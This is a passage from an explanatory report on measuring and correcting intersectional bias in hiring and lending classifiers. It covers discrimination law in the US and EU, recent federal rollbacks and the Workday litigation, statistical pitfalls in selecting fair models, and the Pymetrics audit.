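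Other appeals courts have since departed from it. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about an Asian woman in *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994). In *Frappied v. Affinity Blackjack Hotel* (2020), the Tenth Circuit allowed a disparate-impact claim by women over 40. That ruling matters most here because classifiers usually cause gaps without anyone intending them. These rulings bind only the courts in their own regions, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

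California's Senate Bill 1137, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025, states that the ban on discrimination covers any combination of protected characteristics. The law does not specify how to measure a gap between combined groups or how large a gap is too large.

New York City's Local Law 144 does specify a measurement. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to obtain an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Such an audit would reveal classifier C's gap. But the law sets no minimum ratio, does not cover age or disability, and lets the auditor omit from the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

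Enforcement has also been weak. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day and mentions a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. The city had found one violation among 32 companies, and the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

The EU's highest court took a narrower view in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016). Parris's pension scheme would pay a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Parris, a gay man, turned 60 in 2006, and Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or age, and held that the two grounds together could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone. By this reasoning, classifier C would not discriminate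 against white women.

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, departs from *Parris* by defining pay discrimination to include discrimination based on a combination of sex and another protected ground. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write it into national law. The directive does not apply to lending or to decisions about whom to hire. It also does not require employers to collect data on protected grounds other than sex, so many will lack the data needed to find an intersectional pay gap.

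### Using protected attributes to decide about a person

The law is strictest about using a protected attribute at the moment of decision. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service ranked its aptitude test takers within their own racial group and reported those ranks to employers. Congress banned the practice in 1991. Title VII now forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

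The ban would cover several fairness corrections if an employer used them to score applicants, even if the employer intended to help a disadvantaged group. Separate thresholds for men and women are different cut-offs. Reject option classification changes decisions near the threshold according to a person's group. The sequential method of Hu and colleagues first ranks each person within their own group, which is very close to what the Employment Service did.

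Group-based routing, which sends members of a group to a different model, faces the same objection. Even if every group gets more accurate predictions, two applicants with the same qualifications can receive different scores because one is a woman. A developer could more easily defend routing by features such as job type or length of experience, provided they were not stand-ins for sex or race.

FairHOME's vote over altered copies of a person's record is harder to classify. An employer could argue that nobody is treated differently because of race, since changing someone's recorded race never changes the result. A critic could reply that the underlying model takes race as an input and that the vote is designed to change that model's results. Courts have not yet considered such a method.

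A US lender would find this argument harder to make. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders from considering race, sex and certain other characteristics in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. It makes a partial exception for age, which a statistically sound scoring system may use as long as being 62 or over does not count against an applicant. The default version of FairHOME needs inputs that the regulation prohibits. In the EU, the Court of Justice in 2011 struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

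### Using them in training

Developers can use protected attributes in training without passing them to the finished classifier. MAAT, for example, removes training cases by group and outcome, and the reductions approach weights errors by group. If the developer leaves sex and race out of the inputs, two applicants who differ only in sex or race get the same score.

This makes MAAT easier to defend legally than group thresholds, but its position is still uncertain. Its defenders can argue that the 1991 ban concerns the results of a test, while training determines what the test measures. Opponents can answer that deleting a record because it belongs to a white man with a favourable outcome is a decision based on race and sex, even though that man is not an applicant. Title VII's wording does not settle the disagreement, since its drafters did not have trained classifiers in mind.

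A developer may also lack data on protected attributes. Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending, except for voluntary self-testing, so lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Employers may soon hold less data too. In July 2026 the EEOC moved to end the yearly workforce reports it has required for 60 years, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports cover employees, not applicants, but they require tens of thousands of companies to record demographic information.

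EU data protection law restricts the processing of especially sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to process this data if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from third parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

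The exception would let a provider measure gaps by ethnicity or train a corrected model, but it does not authorise anyone to use ethnicity when deciding about a person. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the exception with a new Article 4a, which would extend the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The same proposal would postpone the rules for high-risk recruitment and credit systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. A developer who wants to rely on the exception should therefore check the amended text.

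### Looking for a less discriminatory model

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has up to three stages. The employee must show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the employee can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice that would serve its needs with less disparate impact.

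Under the statute, the employee therefore has to find the alternative. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers who validate a selection procedure should also investigate suitable alternatives and, if two are about equally valid, use the one with less adverse impact. For age discrimination claims, however, the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, without having to rule out less harmful alternatives.

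When the practice was a written exam, an alternative meant designing and validating a new one. With classifiers, a developer can retrain with different random settings, features or ensemble members and get many models that are about equally accurate but select different people. Some will usually have smaller gaps between groups than others. This makes it easier to argue that a less discriminatory alternative existed, and harder for an employer to claim that only the chosen model would do. It is also a reason to expect the developer to search for alternatives, since applicants rarely have access to the data or the software.

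The opposing argument is that such a search has no clear stopping point. After a developer has tried a thousand models, someone can still ask for one more, and the model that seems best may have a small gap only because of chance in the test data. People can also dispute whether two models are "equally accurate" when one has a higher true-positive rate and the other has better precision.

A less discriminatory alternative is harder to identify when several attributes are protected. Suppose classifiers A and B are equally accurate, but A has a gap only by sex and B only by race. A woman could challenge A by pointing to B. If the employer then switched to B, a non-white applicant could challenge it by pointing to A. An equal mixture of the two passes the four-fifths rule on each attribute, though it still fails for non-white women. A court might accept the mixture as a less discriminatory alternative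 if it considered sex and race separately, but it would see no improvement for non-white women if it recognised them as a group.

### Federal action since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and reconsider the rules behind it. Agencies have since dismantled much of that enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department rescinded its own rule in July, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination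 of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the Health Department. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The most important document for hiring is an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel released on 9 June 2026. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) summarises its argument. The office considers the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they create liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. It argues that disparate-impact law should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

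The opinion would change every stage of a case. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Employees would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that any alternative they propose would be equally effective. Suppose an employer's model is 84% accurate with an impact ratio of 0.67 for women, and an alternative is 83% accurate with a ratio of 0.85. Under the older approach, an employee could argue that the alternative meets the employer's needs well enough, but under the opinion, the one-point loss in accuracy might defeat the claim.

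The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines. Rescinding them would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule and the request to investigate alternatives. Courts could still use the ratio as evidence, as they used other statistics before 1978.

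The effect of these actions depends on whether the legal duty comes from a regulation or a statute. The bans that the Transportation, Education and Health Departments withdrew existed only in regulations on recipients of federal money. Private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce such regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so little remains of the bans once an agency repeals them. In hiring, the ban on disparate impact is in a statute, Title VII. Neither an executive order nor a Justice Department opinion can repeal a statute or bind the courts, and employees can still sue.

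Some states have moved in the opposite direction. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that state regulators apply existing discrimination law in full to automated hiring systems. California's rules, in force since October 2025, make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim. Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect in October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills notes. An employer that hires nationwide therefore still has reason to measure gaps between groups in its hiring outcomes.

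### The Workday litigation

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of how disparate-impact law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its platform and being rejected each time. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools learn from employers' existing staff and reproduce old biases, which the company denies. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites Morehouse College, a historically Black college listed on Mobley's CV, as a possible proxy for race.

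In July 2024 the court let the claims against Workday proceed on the theory that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's "agent" (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). It rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The judge later allowed people over 40 to join the age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday had objected that employers use its tools differently and applicants have different qualifications. The judge replied that everyone in the group shared one central question, whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on older applicants.

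In June 2026 the judge held that California law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that the judge also let a claim about proxies for disability, such as employment gaps, proceed. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

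The plaintiffs asked for class certification on 14 September 2026. On 10 November Workday opposed it and asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The company also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages.

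The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. It has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. The reported claims treat race, sex, age and disability as separate grounds, although Mobley belongs to three of the groups, so the case may not test how the law applies to combinations of grounds.

### Is choosing a model for its group outcomes discrimination?

A developer who trains 50 models without protected attributes as inputs, and then picks the one with the smallest gaps between groups, never treats an applicant differently because of race. But race influenced the choice of model, and with a fixed number of jobs, a different model would have selected different people.

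Opponents of disparate-impact liability regard this as the main problem. The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines pressure employers to make race-based decisions, a charge that CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* reports, and the Federal Trade Commission used similar reasoning when it dropped its cases. The opponents' best precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because hardly any minority candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

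Supporters answer that every model produces some outcome for each group, so ignoring those outcomes does not make the choice of model neutral. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the question in disparate-impact law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. She sees this as protection for qualified workers of all backgrounds. On this view, if two models predict job performance equally well, the one that rejects more women does so for no business reason.

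*Ricci* leaves room for this, because the Court objected to discarding results after candidates had prepared for and taken the exam, and said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), an appeals court upheld a selective school's new admissions criteria. The school board had wanted more racial diversity, and the Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, but the criteria did not use race and applied equally to everyone. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The case concerned the Constitution, not Title VII, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

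The timing of the choice between models is therefore important. An employer that compares models on past data, records its reasons and applies the chosen model to all later applicants is designing a test, but one that switches models after scoring this year's applicants because it dislikes the racial mix is in much the same position as New Haven. Setting a target such as "select equal shares of every group" is also riskier than choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups from those that predict equally well, because the target looks like a quota.

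## Choosing the final model and checking it

Comparing models on past data creates a statistical problem as well as a legal one. If a developer trains many models and picks the one with the smallest gaps, those small gaps may be due to chance. The developer can limit this problem by fixing the selection rule before seeing any results and setting aside some data for a final test.

### From a pool to one model

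The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the groups to compare, the measures of fairness and performance, the limits and the selection rule.
2. Divide the past cases into training data, validation data for comparing candidates, and held-out data.
3. Measure every candidate on the validation data. Discard any candidate that another one matches on every objective and beats on at least one.
4. Apply the selection rule to the remaining candidates, which form the Pareto front.
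5. Test the chosen model once on the held-out data, and report the result whatever it is.

It helps to split the data so that every part has a similar mix of groups and outcomes. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2023) found in *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles* that this made their fairness results somewhat more consistent.

The table shows five hypothetical candidates, with gaps in percentage points.

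| Candidate | Accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84% | 14 | 9 | 22 |
| Q | 83% | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| R | 82% | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| S | 81% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| T | 79% | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Q beats R on everything, so the developer discards R. The other four are on the front, and the choice among them depends on the rule:

- **Limits.** The most accurate candidate with gaps of at most 10 points by sex and by race, and a worst-case gap of at most 15, is Q.
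- **Priority.** The candidate with the smallest worst-case gap, among those within 3 points of the best accuracy, is S.
- **Weights.** If a point of worst-case gap counts as much as a quarter of a point of error, Q has the lowest total. If it counts as much as a full point, S does.

Each rule is defensible, so a developer who has already seen the table can find a reason to choose either candidate. Another drawback of weights is that some candidates on the front can never win. Suppose three candidates have error rates of 16%, 19% and 21%, and worst-case gaps of 22, 18 and 8 points. No weight selects the middle one, because it beats the most accurate only if a point of gap counts for more than 0.75 points of error, and beats the fairest only if a point of gap counts for less than 0.2.

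Feffer and colleagues combined limits with a priority when they compared corrections. They kept settings with an average ratio of selection rates between 0.8 and 1.25, removed those with trivial precision or below-average F1, and then chose the one with the highest precision or recall. The performance requirements matter because the Pareto front cannot exclude a useless model. A classifier that rejects everyone has no gap between groups, so no candidate with a gap can match it on every objective.

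### Why more attributes leave more candidates

A candidate stays on the front if it does better than each other candidate on at least one objective. Every extra protected attribute adds an objective, which gives candidates another way to stay on the front. The table shows how many of 50 candidates would be on the front on average if the objectives were accuracy and one gap per attribute, all unrelated to each other.

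| Protected attributes | Objectives | Candidates on the front, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 19 |
| 5 | 6 | 35 |
| 9 | 10 | 48 |

Real objectives are related, so fewer candidates stay on the front if the gaps tend to shrink together, and more stay if narrowing one gap widens another. Measurement error can also keep weak candidates on the front, since a model that is truly worse on every objective can look better on one by chance. A developer with many groups can therefore use only a few objectives for the front, such as accuracy, the largest single-attribute gap and the worst-case gap, and set limits on the rest.

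Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, offer a way to narrow down a long list of candidate models. Their method learns which differences in feature use go with differences in accuracy and fairness, then groups models that rely on similar features. A lender could then choose models that rely on income over those that have similar fairness gaps but rely on postcode. When there are several protected attributes, however, the fairness score in their main experiment is the worst result on any one of them, so it does not show which attribute is responsible, and it leaves out intersectional groups.

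### Searching for the front during training

Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025), in *APFEx*, build the search for good trade-offs into training. Their method trains a neural network to reduce both its prediction loss and the average gap between all pairs of intersectional groups. At each step it calculates how a small change in the network's parameters would affect each objective, and then uses one of three strategies:

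- Pareto cone projection looks for a change that improves every objective at once.
- Adaptive weighting shifts weight to the objectives that improved least in the previous step.
- Pareto set sampling tries random weights when progress has stalled.

In the second strategy, if ρₖ is the relative improvement in objective k and τ sets how fast the weights adapt, the next weight is:

weightₖ = exp(−τρₖ) / Σ exp(−τρⱼ)

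Mondal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training approaches a point where no small change would improve every objective, but this doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. On the Adult, Compas, German Credit and heart disease data, every version of APFEx that compared intersectional groups had reported gaps of exactly zero, which they call perfect fairness. The accuracies suggest that these models gave everyone the same prediction. On Adult, accuracy was 76%, which is the share of people with low incomes. On Compas, two versions had an accuracy of 45.78% and a third had 54.22%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the first two predicted reoffending for everyone and the third predicted it for no one. The heart disease accuracies, 42.43% and 57.57%, also add up to 100%.

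The results on celebrity photographs are more informative. The task was to recognise smiles, with groups defined by sex and hair colour. The fairest version of APFEx was 84.9% accurate, compared with 85.9% for an uncorrected model, and had gaps of 0.6 points in true-positive rates and 2.5 points in selection rates. The uncorrected model had gaps of about 20 points, but the paper reports the same figures for it in the single-attribute and intersectional comparisons, so it is unclear which groups they describe. M-MAMO, an earlier method that penalises each attribute separately, came close to APFEx, with an accuracy of 84.2% and gaps of 0.7 and 3.4 points.

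### The luckiest of 50 models

Suppose 50 candidates all have a true gap of 10 points, and the validation data measure each gap with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of 50 measurements is on average 2.25 standard errors below the true value:

10 − 2.25 × 3 ≈ 3.3

The winner therefore appears to have a gap of about 3.3 points, although it is no fairer than the others. The apparent gap would be 5.4 points with 10 candidates and 1.8 with 200. Sampling error tends to inflate the worst-case gap of a single model, but choosing the smallest of many gaps lowers the winner's apparent gap.

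Candidates tested on the same people share some of their measurement error, which weakens the effect. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the smallest of the 50 gaps averages 6.6 points.

Selection still helps when the candidates' true gaps differ. Suppose the true gaps average 15 points with a standard deviation of 4, and the independent measurement errors again have a standard deviation of 3. The winner's measured gap averages 3.8 points and its true gap 7.8. Selection has roughly halved the gap relative to the average candidate, but the validation data make the improvement look much larger.

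The main remedy is the final test on held-out data. These data played no part in choosing the model, so the gap measured on them differs from the true gap only by sampling error. This works only once, because if the model fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same data, those data become validation data. A developer who expects to need a second attempt can set aside a second held-out portion at the start.

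Before the final test, the developer can check whether the candidates' measured gaps vary more than chance would predict. If they don't, there is no evidence that any candidate is fairer than the rest, and the developer can choose on other grounds. The developer can also require the measured gap to fall below the limit by some margin. With a limit of 10 points and a standard error of 3, a single model chosen in advance needs a measured gap of about 5 points or less for 95% confidence that its true gap is within the limit. If the model is instead the best of 50 candidates, the same confidence requires a measured gap below 1 point, using the Bonferroni correction. Collecting more validation data or training fewer candidates is usually more practical than requiring such a small gap. Averaging over repeated splits makes the comparison steadier, but it reuses the same people and cannot replace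 the final test.

Even a clean test set may be too small for many groups. If a lender sets aside a fifth of its 12,000 past applicants for testing, 24 groups would average 100 people each, and chance alone could produce a worst-case gap of about 19 points. The lender therefore needs to set its limit for an estimate of the gap that corrects for chance.

### Beating a crude alternative

A correction that narrows a gap and lowers accuracy should at least beat the Fairea baseline, which replaces randomly chosen predictions with the most common outcome. If q is the share replaced, and the original model has a 20-point gap and an accuracy of 80% in a population where 60% of people are unqualified, then on average:

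gap = (1 − q) × 20

accuracy = (1 − q) × 80% + q × 60%

Replacing half of the predictions gives a gap of 10 points and an accuracy of 70%, so a correction that reaches the same gap passes only if its accuracy is above 70%.

Many corrections fail even to beat the baseline. When Chen and colleagues applied 11 methods to two attributes at once, the methods beat it in 52.4% of cases on average, and the weakest method did so in only 9.0%. In 18.4% of cases, the correction worsened both intersectional fairness and performance.

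Passing the test shows only that a correction is better than this baseline. A method that cuts a 20-point gap to 19 points without losing accuracy passes, although nearly all of the gap remains. The test also does not measure who gains. When the most common outcome is rejection, the baseline narrows the gap by rejecting more people, and a correction can beat it by doing the same with less loss of accuracy. Finally, the test does not compare the correction with a better alternative, such as reweighting the training data.

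The same correction can also fail when performance is measured by accuracy and pass when it is measured by F1 averaged over both outcomes. In the Adult data, predicting a low income for everyone is 76% accurate, so replacing half the predictions of a model with 84% accuracy with this constant prediction still leaves 80%, which is hard for a correction to beat. The averaged F1 falls much further because a constant prediction never identifies anyone with a high income.

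### Whether the results hold on other data

Feffer and colleagues tested how much fairness varies when the data are split differently. They combined eight corrections with four kinds of ensemble on 13 datasets, using five rounds of three-way splits for each setting. Bagging trains copies of one model on random samples of the data, and stacking trains a final model on the members' outputs. In each table cell, the first number is fairness, based on the ratio of selection rates (higher is better), and the second is its volatility across splits (lower is better). Each is scaled separately from 0 to 1.

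| Type of correction | No ensemble | Bagging | Boosting | Voting | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42, 0.18 | 0.31, 0.08 | 0.33, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.09 | 0.39, 0.19 |
| To the data | 0.73, 0.38 | 0.54, 0.19 | 0.69, 0.39 | 0.51, 0.35 | 0.61, 0.27 |
| To the training | 0.87, 0.44 | 0.80, 0.28 | 0.87, 0.26 | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.39 |
| To the predictions | 0.53, 0.24 | 0.44, 0.08 | 0.41, 0.12 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.27 |

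Without an ensemble, every type of correction made models fairer on average but less stable. Bagging reduced volatility by between 36% and 67% in all four comparisons, but also reduced fairness somewhat. Voting among models corrected during training cut the fairness score from 0.87 to 0.40 and did not improve stability, although the paper describes the loss of fairness from ensembles as slight. The study compared an advantaged group, such as white men in the Adult data, with everyone else, so it does not show how stable the gaps are among the remaining groups.

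Stability can change which finalist is the better choice. Suppose the limit on the gap is 10 points. One model's gap averages 6 points across splits with a standard deviation of 5, and another's averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1. If the gaps are roughly normal, the first model exceeds the limit in about 21% of splits and the second in about 2%.

Testing a model on a different population is a harder test than using a new split of the same data. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit that tries corrections to the data, the training and the predictions, singly and in combination, and compares groups defined by race and gender. On simulated datasets, each containing a bias that a particular correction targets, single corrections narrowed the gap in equalized odds by 1.8 points on average, and combinations by 3.3.

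The results were much worse on real medical records. The task was to predict strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The models were trained on patients from six US states and tested on later patients from five other states.

| Result on the stroke data | Single corrections | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a smaller equalized-odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
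| Runs with a smaller selection-rate gap | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Average change in equalized-odds gap (points) | +7.2 | +16.3 |
| Average change in selection-rate gap (points) | +6.1 | +15.9 |

Most runs did not narrow the gaps, and combining corrections more than doubled the average harm, but some combinations helped. For a random forest, reweighting followed by an ensemble trained on group-balanced samples cut the equalized-odds gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points without reducing accuracy. However, the paper highlights this combination because it did well among many, so part of the improvement may be due to luck. The test data included only 679 Black patients. If they had strokes at the average rate, there were about 50 cases each among Black men and Black women, too few to measure a 5-point improvement reliably.

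FairSelect is therefore strong evidence against assuming that the effects of corrections add together, but weak evidence for any particular combination. A developer who combines corrections should test the final combination and each correction separately.

### Pymetrics: a passed audit and a later study

Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers, shows how such checks work in practice. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, the company trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. The classifier then recommends applicants who score above 0.5.

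The company pymetrics says it tests candidate models against the four-fifths rule and retrains them as necessary (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*). Researchers at Northeastern University audited this process in summer 2020. Their main question was whether the source code faithfully applied the rule (*Algorithm Audits*). They published the case in 2021 with pymetrics staff as co-authors (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*). The company funded the study, which found that the seven models inspected were trained with constraints against adverse impact.

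The audit mainly checked the software, not what happened to applicants later. Classifier C passes the rule by sex and by race separately, but even if the rule is coded correctly, C may fail it for groups defined by both sex and race.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined the outcomes for 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company had also pooled the data in an earlier analysis and found no ratio below 0.8.

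The results were different when the researchers examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had adverse impact against them. Those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

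Pooling hides such gaps because they can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Classifier C's gaps cancel out across groups in the same way.

The 2026 study did examine intersectional groups, in an appendix. The table shows some of the results.

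| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 5.2% | 19.5% |

An audit by sex alone would have found almost no adverse impact, although 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Counting Black women and Black men separately raises the affected share of Black applicants' applications from about 26% to 39%. Part of this increase may come from the comparison itself, because the best-treated of many small groups tends to have a higher measured rate than the best-treated of a few large ones. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities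 resemble those by race for both men and women, so the figures do not show that Black women faced an additional disadvantage compared with Black men.

Adverse impact appeared even though the company screened its models for it. Retraining until a model passes is a form of selection, so some models may have passed by luck. Real applicants may also have differed from the people in the company's test data. The researchers could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not distinguish between these explanations. They also could not determine whether the models identified good workers or whether fairer alternatives existed. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

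The study also found a problem that an employer could not detect from its own records. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations from pymetrics, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant to two of them got the same score twice.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits will not produce accountability on their own. They are more useful when a reviewer can see how the developer reached the final model, and not only its best results. The reviewer should ask for:

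- the dated plan, with the groups, measures, limits and selection rule, and any later changes;
- the number of models trained, including those the developer discarded, and how often anyone used the held-out data;
- held-out results for the uncorrected model, a constant decision and a simple correction such as reweighting;
- every group's size, rates and confidence intervals before and after correction, including intersectional groups and those marked "not enough data";
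- separate results for each position, branch or hospital, since New York City's guidance for hiring audits appears to let vendors pool them;
- results across several splits and, if possible, on people from a later period or another place;
- a test of the complete system in use, including its threshold, its combination rule and any human decisions that follow.

Monitoring after deployment also needs a plan. If two groups each have 50 applicants a month and selection rates near 50%, the monthly difference in their rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which falls to about 3 points when a year of data is combined. Monthly checks can therefore detect only large, sudden changes, and detecting slower ones requires cumulative data. Testing 24 groups every month at the 5% level would also produce about 14 false alarms a year if nothing had changed, so the organisation should decide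 beforehand what result will trigger an investigation.

True-positive rates are harder to monitor than selection rates. A lender learns who repays only months later, and only among the people it approved, so it cannot see how many qualified people it rejected. Approving a small random sample of applicants below the threshold would supply that information but cause some extra defaults.

Changing the threshold, retraining a member classifier or adding a new group of customers can change the gaps, so the model needs another test on fresh data after each of these changes. The plan should also name someone with the authority to suspend the model if it exceeds a limit.
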